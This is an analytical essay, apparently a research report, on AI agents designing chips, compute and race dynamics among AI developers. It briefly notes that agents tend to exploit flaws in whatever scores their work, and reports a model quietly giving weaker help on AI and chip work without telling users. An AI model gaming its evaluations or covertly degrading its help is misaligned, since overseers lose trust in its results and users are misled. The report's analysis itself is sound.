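In 2026 several groups went from automating single steps of chip design to automating complete designs. Krishna and colleagues gave their agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. In twelve hours it produced a complete layout and tested the design against a reference simulator. The processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, short of the 1.6 requested, and was about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. The agent made some odd mistakes. It once reasoned, as a software programmer might, that fewer lines of code would make a circuit faster. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide such systems.

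Two months later the team reported on a much harder task in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). The new version of the agent took 80 hours to design hardware for running language models, based on TurboQuant, a Google method that reduces the memory such models need while they generate text. It fitted the design to a programmable chip, which engineers can rewire after manufacture, and found and fixed an error in one of its own arithmetic units. However, the team had too few servers to simulate more than a very short text, so even an agent that designs quickly needs compute to check its work.

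*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Berkeley, reports the largest measured gain. The team used AI agents to improve an open-source processor that university researchers had developed for more than a decade. In each round, some agents studied different parts of the processor and proposed changes, one wrote them into the design, and others fixed errors and tuned the result. Every few rounds, another agent combined the best designs. The tests ran where the agents couldn't tamper with them, because agents tend to exploit flaws in whatever scores their work.

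In under a month, the processor became 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. It did 85% more work per clock cycle, and its clock ran 27% faster. Its area also grew by 33%, so its speed per unit of area was about 1.76 times what it had been. Cui and colleagues had spent many months getting the agents' set-up right before that final run.

The agents started from a design well behind the best commercial processors and had access to a review of how industry designs its chips. Catching up with known techniques is easier than going beyond them, so the result is better evidence of how quickly AI could help a weak chip designer catch up than of how much it could help a leading one advance. The agents also worked on a general-purpose processor, whereas AI chips depend more on rows of arithmetic units and on memory.

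People were still involved in most of this work. In the project behind *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents wrote and checked the logic. All these results come from simulations, layout software or programmable chips, and manufacturing can still expose problems that these miss.

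After leaving Google, Goldie and Mirhoseini launched Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. It aims to cut chip design from years to weeks and use the better chips to train better AI. By January 2026 it had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion and had fewer than ten employees, according to Peddie in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. In *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence*, Chahal, Mhatre and Cader (2026), who have invested in Ricursive, describe its plan for a system that would handle the whole design process and let a company develop an AI model and its chip together.

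### Better chips and more chips

A better design gets more computing out of the same wafer. If a new chip does 20% more work for its area, a factory at full capacity turns out 20% more compute without any new machines. Chips already in data centres don't improve, though. If a third of a developer's chips are new each year, a design that is 20% better adds only about 7% to the developer's total compute in the first year.

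Making more chips depends on factories, which AI that writes circuit code does not build. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a new leading-edge factory takes years to build and equip. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory, nearly all of which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, and a specialised packaging line to join the memory to the chip. A shortage of any one of these holds up the finished product.

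AI can still help here in small ways. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a company working on chip manufacturing, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of the printing process several times faster. Software can also relieve a shortage of memory. TurboQuant, for example, cuts the working memory a model needs while generating text to about a quarter. To speed up chip production itself, AI would have to shorten the time it takes to build factories and machines, which probably requires robots or very good management of human builders.

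### How much faster the whole cycle gets

Suppose designing a chip takes 18 months, the low end of the range that Verkor and Sequoia give, and manufacturing, packaging and installing it takes another nine months, an illustrative figure. Suppose AI then cuts design to three months, the low end of what Krishna and colleagues forecast for teams using agents like theirs.

| Case | Design | Manufacture to installation | Full cycle |
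|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 18 months | 9 months | 27 months |
| AI shortens design | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| AI makes design instant | 0 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| AI shortens design, factories also speed up | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Design becomes six times faster, but the full cycle becomes only 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law applies here too, because manufacture and installation take as long as before. Krishna and colleagues raise the same concern about agents that handle only some design steps. Once design is six times faster, cutting three months from manufacture and installation saves as much time as making design instant.

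As the cycle gets shorter, a mistake also lengthens it by a larger proportion. If the first chips from the factory have a serious fault and correcting it takes another five months (again an illustrative figure), the 12-month cycle becomes 17 months, and the correction takes longer than the original design did. A company that saved time by checking less could easily lose all of it.

A shorter cycle means each chip is based on newer ideas. It doesn't necessarily mean new chips come out more often, because large suppliers already have several generations in development at once. Google announced TurboQuant in March 2026. A company that started designing a chip for it that month would have the chip running in data centres in June 2028 on the 27-month schedule, or in March 2027 on the 12-month one. AI models change so quickly that a chip built for a particular method could be out of date by June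 2028.

### Who gets the better chips

Most AI developers buy from the same few suppliers, above all Nvidia. If Nvidia uses AI to design a chip that is twice as good, all its customers can buy it, so the developers' ranking may not change much even though they all move faster. Similarly, Forethought thinks a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while an explosion that also needed chips and factories would involve many companies and countries.

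The design tools are spreading too. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available for purchase in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*. The Berkeley group plans to release its system as open source. Ricursive wants to let companies without chip designers order custom chips, which Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* calls a "designless" approach. Verkor's three-person team had a hardware design for Google's TurboQuant about six weeks after Google announced the method.

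A developer that designs its own chips can use its best unreleased model for the design work, fit the chip to the model it plans to train next, and keep the result to itself. Google has its TPUs, Amazon has a chip called Trainium, and OpenAI is working with the chip company Broadcom. Google also rents TPUs to outside customers, though, so it doesn't keep all of the benefit.

Chip factories share detailed data on their newest processes only under non-disclosure agreements, so the Berkeley group couldn't show that data to its agents and used an old, openly documented process as a guide instead. Cui and colleagues point out that anyone able to give a model the newer data could use the same system for modern chips. That favours large chip companies and the few developers with close ties to a factory.

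Supply contracts could matter more than design. If the leader has a six-month head start in AI and the chip cycle takes 12 months, its rival would reach the same level of AI while the leader's first AI-designed chips were still in the factory. The leader's chips would arrive six months before the rival's, provided it had reserved wafers, memory and packaging early enough. It might have to pay for that capacity before it knew the chip's design.

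## Whether a head start widens or closes

Suppose two developers have the same number of staff, the same chips and the same methods, but one is four months ahead. The rival will be able to do in four months whatever the leader can do today, so the head start stays at four months however fast capability rises. If the leader's capability in month t is C(t), the rival's is C(t − 4). The capability gap is therefore C(t) − C(t − 4), which is what the leader has gained in the last four months, and it grows whenever progress speeds up.

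Suppose research becomes ten times faster once a developer's AI reaches a certain level. The leader gets there in month 0 and the rival in month 4. The table shows each developer's progress from that level, in months of work at the old pace.

| Month | Leader | Rival | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

For 4 months only the leader works at the new speed, and the gap grows from 4 months of progress to 40. Then the rival speeds up too and the gap stops growing. For comparison, OpenAI took about 37 months to get from GPT-4, in March 2023, to GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

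Yet the leader would still lose its lead if it stopped work for four months. If it stopped in month 8, the rival would catch up in month 12, when it also reached 80. The rival always needs four months to get to where the leader is now, however much progress that involves.

Because AI progress has sped up, the same head start in time already gives a larger lead in capability. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A four-month head start is a lead of about 2 points at the slower rate and almost 5 at the faster one.

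Unlike real developers, the rival in this simple case learns nothing from the leader and has everything the leader had four months earlier.

### How rivals catch up

A result is easier to reach once someone has shown it's possible. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one breakthrough other developers know the effort is worthwhile and put resources into repeating it. Its estimates suggest that R1 took about a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

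Published methods can spread quickly. Verkor, for example, designed hardware for Google's TurboQuant within about six weeks. Using a method in a new model takes longer. Even if a rival understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, Epoch AI estimates that it would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Publication also helps the leader, because large companies read smaller companies' papers.

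Researchers who change employer carry unpublished knowledge, including what their old company tried without success. Meta hired heavily in 2025 to staff a new superintelligence lab, and in April 2026 Epoch AI still thought it too early to judge the result. By mid-September, Meta was one of four American companies whose new models ranked ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If the hiring led to this, it took about a year to show results, but Meta also has a great deal of compute, so the hiring may not be the cause.

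Staff moves don't reliably favour the developer that is behind. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but frontier developers also recruit from everyone else. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic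 to that model within 24 hours.

Collecting the data is therefore very quick, but how much it helps is less clear. American security agencies think it helps a lot. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and treats distillation as the core of their development strategy. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, although GPT-5 came out about seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later updates of the two DeepSeek models.

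Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable. Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities in so short a time, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). If a full training run takes about three months, Moonshot must have started K3 well before Fable came out, and could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages.

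Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, which is not enough to offset a rival's tenfold advantage. Some abilities also seem to require large-scale trial-and-error learning, which copied answers can't replace. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, accepted that distillation helps developers catch up faster, but thought the actual effect of the three campaigns was very mixed, and DeepSeek's quite small.

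A better test may be under way. In October 2026 Anthropic said new safeguards had cut by 90–99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as much as the security agencies say, their models should now fall further behind. But the United States tightened Chinese access to rented chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to separate the two effects.

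A developer makes a model open-weight by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anybody can download, run and modify it. This is the quickest legal way to catch up, since a company with no model of its own can have one the same day. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its own coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Open weights bring everyone up to the level of the best open model, which is still some months behind the frontier. Companies could lose this way of catching up if developers stop publishing weights, and both Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of moving towards closed models.

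Theft could be faster still, because a thief could take a model that its developer has not released. In the example above, a rival that stole the leader's model in month 0 could immediately use it as a researcher and avoid the entire delay created by the head start. The rival would still need the chips to run the model, and would not automatically get the training methods behind it. The American government publicly accused Chinese developers of theft in July and September 2026, but those accusations concerned distillation, not stolen weights, so they are little evidence of how quickly a thief could put a frontier model to use.

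### How leaders stay ahead

Rivals can't distil a model until they can use it. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 but kept models of that class from the public until it released Fable 5 in June, partly because it considered them too dangerous (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The newest models behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up were also unreleased. Each month that a company keeps a model to itself delays by a month when rivals can start learning from it.

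Developers also keep their methods secret. Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's cuts to METR's study by calling the missing details commercially sensitive and saying that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat. His argument only makes sense if the speed-up comes at least partly from knowledge that rivals could use, because an explanation would not help them much if it came entirely from having a better model.

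The leader also gets to use its best research assistant before anyone else. In the simple case this makes the capability gap larger but leaves the head start alone, because the rival gets an equally good assistant of its own four months later. The head start shrinks if the rival can rent the leader's assistant before then. Suppose the assistant doubles the speed of research for whoever uses it:

| When the rival can use the leader's assistant | Head start afterwards | Capability gap afterwards, at the old pace |
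|---|---|---|
| Never, so it waits for its own | 4 months | 8 months |
| After two months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Immediately | 2 months | 4 months |

A leader that sells its best model to everybody therefore gives away part of its head start. In June 2026 Anthropic partly prevented this by limiting the help Fable 5 gives with building frontier language models or designing AI chips. The model's system card described the limits (Willison 2026), which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At first Claude would give weaker help without telling the user. After two days of protest from researchers, Anthropic kept the restriction but began openly sending such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8 (The Next Web 2026).

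Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else should have access to it. Few companies would volunteer to do this. Under the assumptions in the table, the rival would work at double speed while the leader stayed at the old pace, and the four-month head start would disappear in four months.

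Anthropic's restriction protects its head start only if other companies' assistants are much worse than Claude, because a rival can use its own model or rent one from a third company. When several developers have similarly capable models, limiting access to one company's model does little to hinder the others.

### How big the gaps are now

The lead among frontier developers has changed often. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release, and no model since has stayed there much longer than three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder reported in 2026 that first place had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Companies change places less often than models do, because a company can overtake itself, as OpenAI did in 2025 when o3-pro replaced o3. Still, the lead has moved between companies.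 Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes Google pulling ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic then overtaking OpenAI in sales to businesses, and OpenAI returning to the top group in April 2026 with GPT-5.5.

Nearly all of this happened among American companies. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Several groups have estimated how far behind Chinese and open-weight models are. The two categories overlap heavily because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

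Epoch AI measures the delay on its own index and, in *Open-weight models*, on a separate index for cyber skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb, uses the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests with public questions and tests with secret ones. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also made estimates. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the UK institute's figures, and The Decoder reported CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

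| Estimate | What trails the frontier | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Open-weight models | 2–3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open-weight models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
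| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

The longer delays on private tests are probably more accurate, because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public questions. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it nearer to the older GPT-5. CAISI is part of the American government, which has a stake in the answer, but its result fits the other private tests.

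The estimates also disagree about the trend. By the UK institute's figures, the gap has narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's average rose from three months in October 2025 to four. CAISI saw the gap widening, but it looked fairly steady on Artificial Analysis' index.

Rankings in the autumn of 2026 differed even more on how far Chinese models trailed American ones. In October, Chinese models were 3% behind on a test called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November, the best public model on Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that China's lag could grow to nine months. Newer American models account for some of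 the difference between the two results, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its method. A percentage gap on one test is also a poor guide to how many months behind a model is, since scores bunch together once models get most of the questions right.

A model's position can change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released new models. Even at its launch, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot had chosen to publish, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

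Together, the figures look more like a fairly constant head start than a runaway lead. For about three years the delay has mostly stayed between a few months and a year, with no clear trend. But the length of the delay doesn't by itself show the size of the capability gap. The four-month delay that Epoch AI measured in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart.

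### What public rankings miss

A public ranking can only include models that outsiders can test, and it dates them by their release. If the leader keeps each new model to itself for three months and its rival releases models immediately, a four-month head start in the ranking is really seven months. If only the rival delays its releases by three months, the real head start is one month. If the rival delays them by more than four months, it is actually ahead, and the ranking has the order wrong.

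Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5, but about three months after Anthropic revealed Mythos, which Anthropic must have finished training earlier. Outsiders who compared only the release dates of Fable and K3 could easily have concluded that Moonshot had almost caught up with Anthropic.

Unreleased models matter most for self-improvement, because a developer uses them to build the next generation. METR's study gives a partial view of Anthropic's unreleased models. METR had no matching access to OpenAI or Google for the same months, so the study can't show whether Anthropic's unreleased models were ahead of theirs, or by how long.

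## What compute and money add

So far the leader and its rival have had the same amount of compute, and the rival has stayed the same number of months behind. Real developers have very different amounts. With enough compute, a rival can overtake the leader even if the leader never slows down. How much compute the rival needs depends mainly on how far behind it is and how much it can copy.

### Three uses for the same chips

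A frontier developer uses its chips to serve customers and to do capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods) and safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a developer divides its compute among these uses. In Gan's baseline, 50% goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. What Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, lasts 18 months in this baseline.

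If the developer does more safety research with chips that were serving customers, its next models arrive on schedule, but it sells less and has less money for chips later. If it takes the chips from capability research, customers notice nothing at first, but every later model is late. Halving capability research lengthens the takeoff period by only about four months, because the stock of chips keeps growing and the developer reaches the later stages with more of them. Taking chips from safety research leaves more for customers and capability research, but the developer then understands each new model less well when it arrives.

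Real companies differ a lot in how they divide their chips. According to Gan, OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went on research, model development, internal use and free users. Paying customers' share therefore fell while Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold. Anthropic told investors that demand had historically exceeded its capacity, and Gan infers that it sells less than customers would buy to keep chips for research. Safety work got about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, according to a rough estimate covering one week.

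### Four times the compute, twice the pace

To work out how much extra compute helps a rival, we need to know how research speed responds to it. Gan gives a simple rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a study of why companies race:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^(1/2)

The exponent, 1/2, is the research elasticity, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. This is plausible because a developer runs its most promising experiments first and learns less from each extra one.

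Research productivity is how much research progress a given amount of compute produces, and it rises as better models help with the research. Gan measures capability on an index that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and assumes that productivity rises tenfold between the two. A developer that is behind on the index therefore has a worse model to help with its research as well as a worse product.

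Now give a follower four times the leader's compute, and let both spend the same share of it on research. The extra compute doubles the follower's pace, while its weaker models reduce it by a factor that depends on the gap:

follower's pace ÷ leader's pace = 2 × 10^(−gap)

A follower with four times the leader's compute moves 1.26 times as fast as the leader when the gap is 0.2, so it catches up. When the gap is 0.4, it moves only 0.8 times as fast and falls further behind. The two are equally fast when 10^gap = 2, which is a gap of about 0.30, and the leader pulls away at any larger gap.

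Gan's equations also show how long a follower would need to overtake the leader. The table is for a follower that starts six months behind, a gap of about 0.06 on the index, and copies nothing from the leader.

| Follower's compute, as a multiple of the leader's | Pace at equal capability | Gap below which it gains | Overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.05 | Never, as the leader finishes first |
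| 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 14 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.15 | 9 months |
| 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 4.4 months |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.50 | 2.2 months |

By this estimate, a six-month head start is worth about as much as having a third more compute throughout the takeoff. A rival with a smaller compute advantage than that can't catch up in time.

Extra compute also has to arrive early. In Gan's scenario, a leader at full speed needs about 12 months to cover the first 0.30 of the index and less than six weeks to cover the last 0.30. A rival that has the same compute as the leader but starts six months behind could still finish level by quadrupling its compute in month 16, but no later. Installing that many chips takes time, so the rival would have to order them long before it knew how the race was going.

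### What the 0.30 threshold rests on

Gan chose the main inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from data. If the elasticity were 0.3 instead of 0.5, four times the compute would raise the pace by only half, and the threshold would fall to 0.18. If the pace rose in proportion to compute, the threshold would be 0.60. The assumed tenfold rise in productivity matters as much. With a threefold rise the follower could gain from as far back as 0.63, and with a thirtyfold rise only from within 0.20. The formula also treats the two developers' researchers and methods as equally good.

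The most doubtful assumption is that the follower copies nothing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds copying to the same equations. In that version, the follower closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month just by learning from the leader, which accounts for 81% of its progress at the start. Gan did not measure that share either, but derived it from a forecasting group's judgement that a follower six months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped completely.

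If leaks close the same fraction of the gap each month, copying can still help a follower more than 0.30 behind gain on the leader, but mostly at the start of the takeoff period. At a gap of 0.30, copying would add about 0.03 of the index a month. That is more than twice the leader's own pace at the start, but less than a tenth of its pace at the end, which is about 0.35 a month.

### Who has the compute

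Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that the five leading American developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
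| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's superintelligence lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, so these figures are already out of date. The ranges for the top two overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

A lead in total compute gives a smaller lead in research speed. OpenAI had about 46% more total compute than Anthropic, but it spent about half of its 2025 compute on research, while Anthropic spent about 60%. OpenAI therefore had about 22% more compute for research. By the square-root rule, that would make its research only about 10% faster.

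Most developers don't own the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that share is its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything. SpaceX has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a rival's chips now help train or run Claude and Gemini.

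Frontier developers could also get more compute without anyone making more chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably goes to other users, and a developer with enough money can outbid them.

The gap between countries is much wider than the gap between American companies. The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of power for computing, by Epoch AI's estimate. In a November comparison by Epoch AI, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. A developer with 7% of a rival's research compute and equally good models would move at about 26% of its pace. Developers use many sites, though,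 so comparing two of them gives only a rough guide to the national totals.

### Export controls

China's shortage of chips is partly the result of deliberate American policy. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Nvidia then designed a slower chip for Chinese customers, the H800, which the government restricted in October 2023. The government has since loosened some rules and tightened others.

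The effect of export controls on hardware is easier to see than their effect on models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with no clear trend, even though American companies' compute has grown enormously in that time. The controls may have failed, or Chinese developers might have caught up by now without them. The figures fit both explanations, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips.

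Gan's simulations give some idea of the size of the effect by measuring how long a leader with a six-month head start could stop completely before the follower caught up.

| Change to the follower | Time to catch a stopped leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Its research compute grows more slowly, halving the growth of its research capacity | 13.3 months |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months |
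| It copies from the leader at half the rate | 14.9 months |

A few extra weeks is a small gain for a policy that is hard to carry out. Under the square-root rule, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter requires taking away about 44% of its research compute. The rows differ in how severe the change is, so they don't show that stopping leaks works better than restricting chips. Gan finds that the two add about the same time when the cuts are small and equal in percentage.

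Removing the shortage altogether would matter much more. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind and copying nothing, would catch a stopped leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. It would need less than six months because it has more compute now than the leader had when making the same progress. If the controls are the main reason that Chinese developers lack chips, they give the United States several months of safety margin in this scenario, though much less if Huawei can make up the shortfall.

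### Whether resources decide the order

Anthropic had the best public model in November 2026 despite ranking third in compute, just ahead of Meta. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis' index, 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although this score leaves out a larger version that Meta has. Muse Wonder was also slightly behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer has far fewer resources than Meta. Meta had been among the richest developers for years, yet its disappointing 2025 models led it to rebuild its AI lab.

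DeepSeek is the usual example of a poor developer that kept up. It reported training V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800 chips for about $5.6 million. DeepSeek itself pointed out that this figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. The omitted costs are large. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and much less on final runs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

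The square-root rule makes these upsets less surprising. A developer with half its rival's research compute can keep pace if its methods are 1.4 times as productive, and differences of that size between research teams are plausible. With a hundredth of the compute, it would need methods ten times as productive. That may be why the order changes among the five large American developers, while no developer with a tiny fraction of their compute has led the field. A small developer can be very good at copying the leaders but still need many chips to overtake them.

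Resources could matter more as AI takes over research, because a company can have only as many AI researchers as its chips can run.

### How revenue buys compute

A good model attracts customers, their payments buy chips, and the chips help to train a better model. Anthropic went through this cycle quickly. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), so investors covered the difference. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion and took in $16.3 billion. Compute costs fell from 201% to 55% of revenue in a year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Customers now pay for the chips that serve them and for many of the chips that train the next model.

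Investors then added far more. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total, in an offering that closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The combined amount is about 13 times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year. A developer with a lead of a few months can therefore raise enough money for years of computing, if investors expect the lead to last.

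Rivals can raise money too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But it had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and its revenue for the year will be lower than the annualised figure. OpenAI probably still needs outside money to pay for its chips, while Anthropic, at its current size, may not.

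Each extra dollar adds less research speed than the one before. A leader with twice its rival's revenue might afford twice the compute, but by the square-root rule it would do research only about 1.4 times as fast. It also has to use some of the new compute to serve the customers who provided the money. Some of its payments go to competitors. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes. When Anthropic does well, Google earns money it can spend on Gemini.

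### If the borrowing dries up

Companies have to book compute years before they know what they will need. Anthropic has made agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional, according to a New York Times count cited by The Indian Express. The cloud companies that build the data centres borrow heavily. In late November 2026, the largest were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England warned then that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because companies often invest in their own customers. Nvidia, for example, buys shares in Anthropic, which pays for computing on Nvidia's chips. Trouble at one company can then spread to its suppliers and investors.

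Share prices on the Nasdaq, where many technology companies list, had already dropped more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in October and at $1.2–1.3 trillion after a sharp fall on 5 November, according to The Paypers. The offering nevertheless broke records and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so investors were still willing to buy shares in the strongest developers.

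A fall in borrowing would probably hurt weaker developers first. Existing chips would keep running, but cloud companies would build fewer data centres, and lenders would want to see customers who could pay. Google and Meta could draw on their advertising profits, and Anthropic on revenue from its customers. A developer that depends on new investment for each training run would have to scale back its plans. If a leader and a rival started with equal compute, and the leader's still quadrupled over a year while the rival's only doubled, the rival would end the year working at about 71% of the leader's pace, before counting the leader's better models.

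The leader would also be at risk. If its revenue fell short, Anthropic would still owe much of what it has promised to pay for computing, while a smaller rival with few commitments could rent the unused capacity cheaply. A mild fall in borrowing would favour the developers with the most paying customers, but a fall severe enough to cut customers' own spending on AI could hurt the developer that had promised to spend the most on computing.

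## Whether a lead can become lasting dominance

A lead in AI capability doesn't by itself give a developer the power to stop rivals from doing what they want, such as building a competing AI. To get that power, the leader has to turn its better AI into sales, weapons, access to other people's computers or control of a government. Some of these steps need factories, customers or soldiers, which better AI doesn't automatically provide.

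### From better AI to power over rivals

Many customers can switch to a better model within days, so a company can gain a market quickly and lose it just as fast. To keep it, the company needs something harder to undo, such as long contracts, customers whose whole way of working depends on its product, or a claim on most of the world's future chips. Customers or suppliers have to agree to each of these, competition authorities can object, and factories still have to make the chips.

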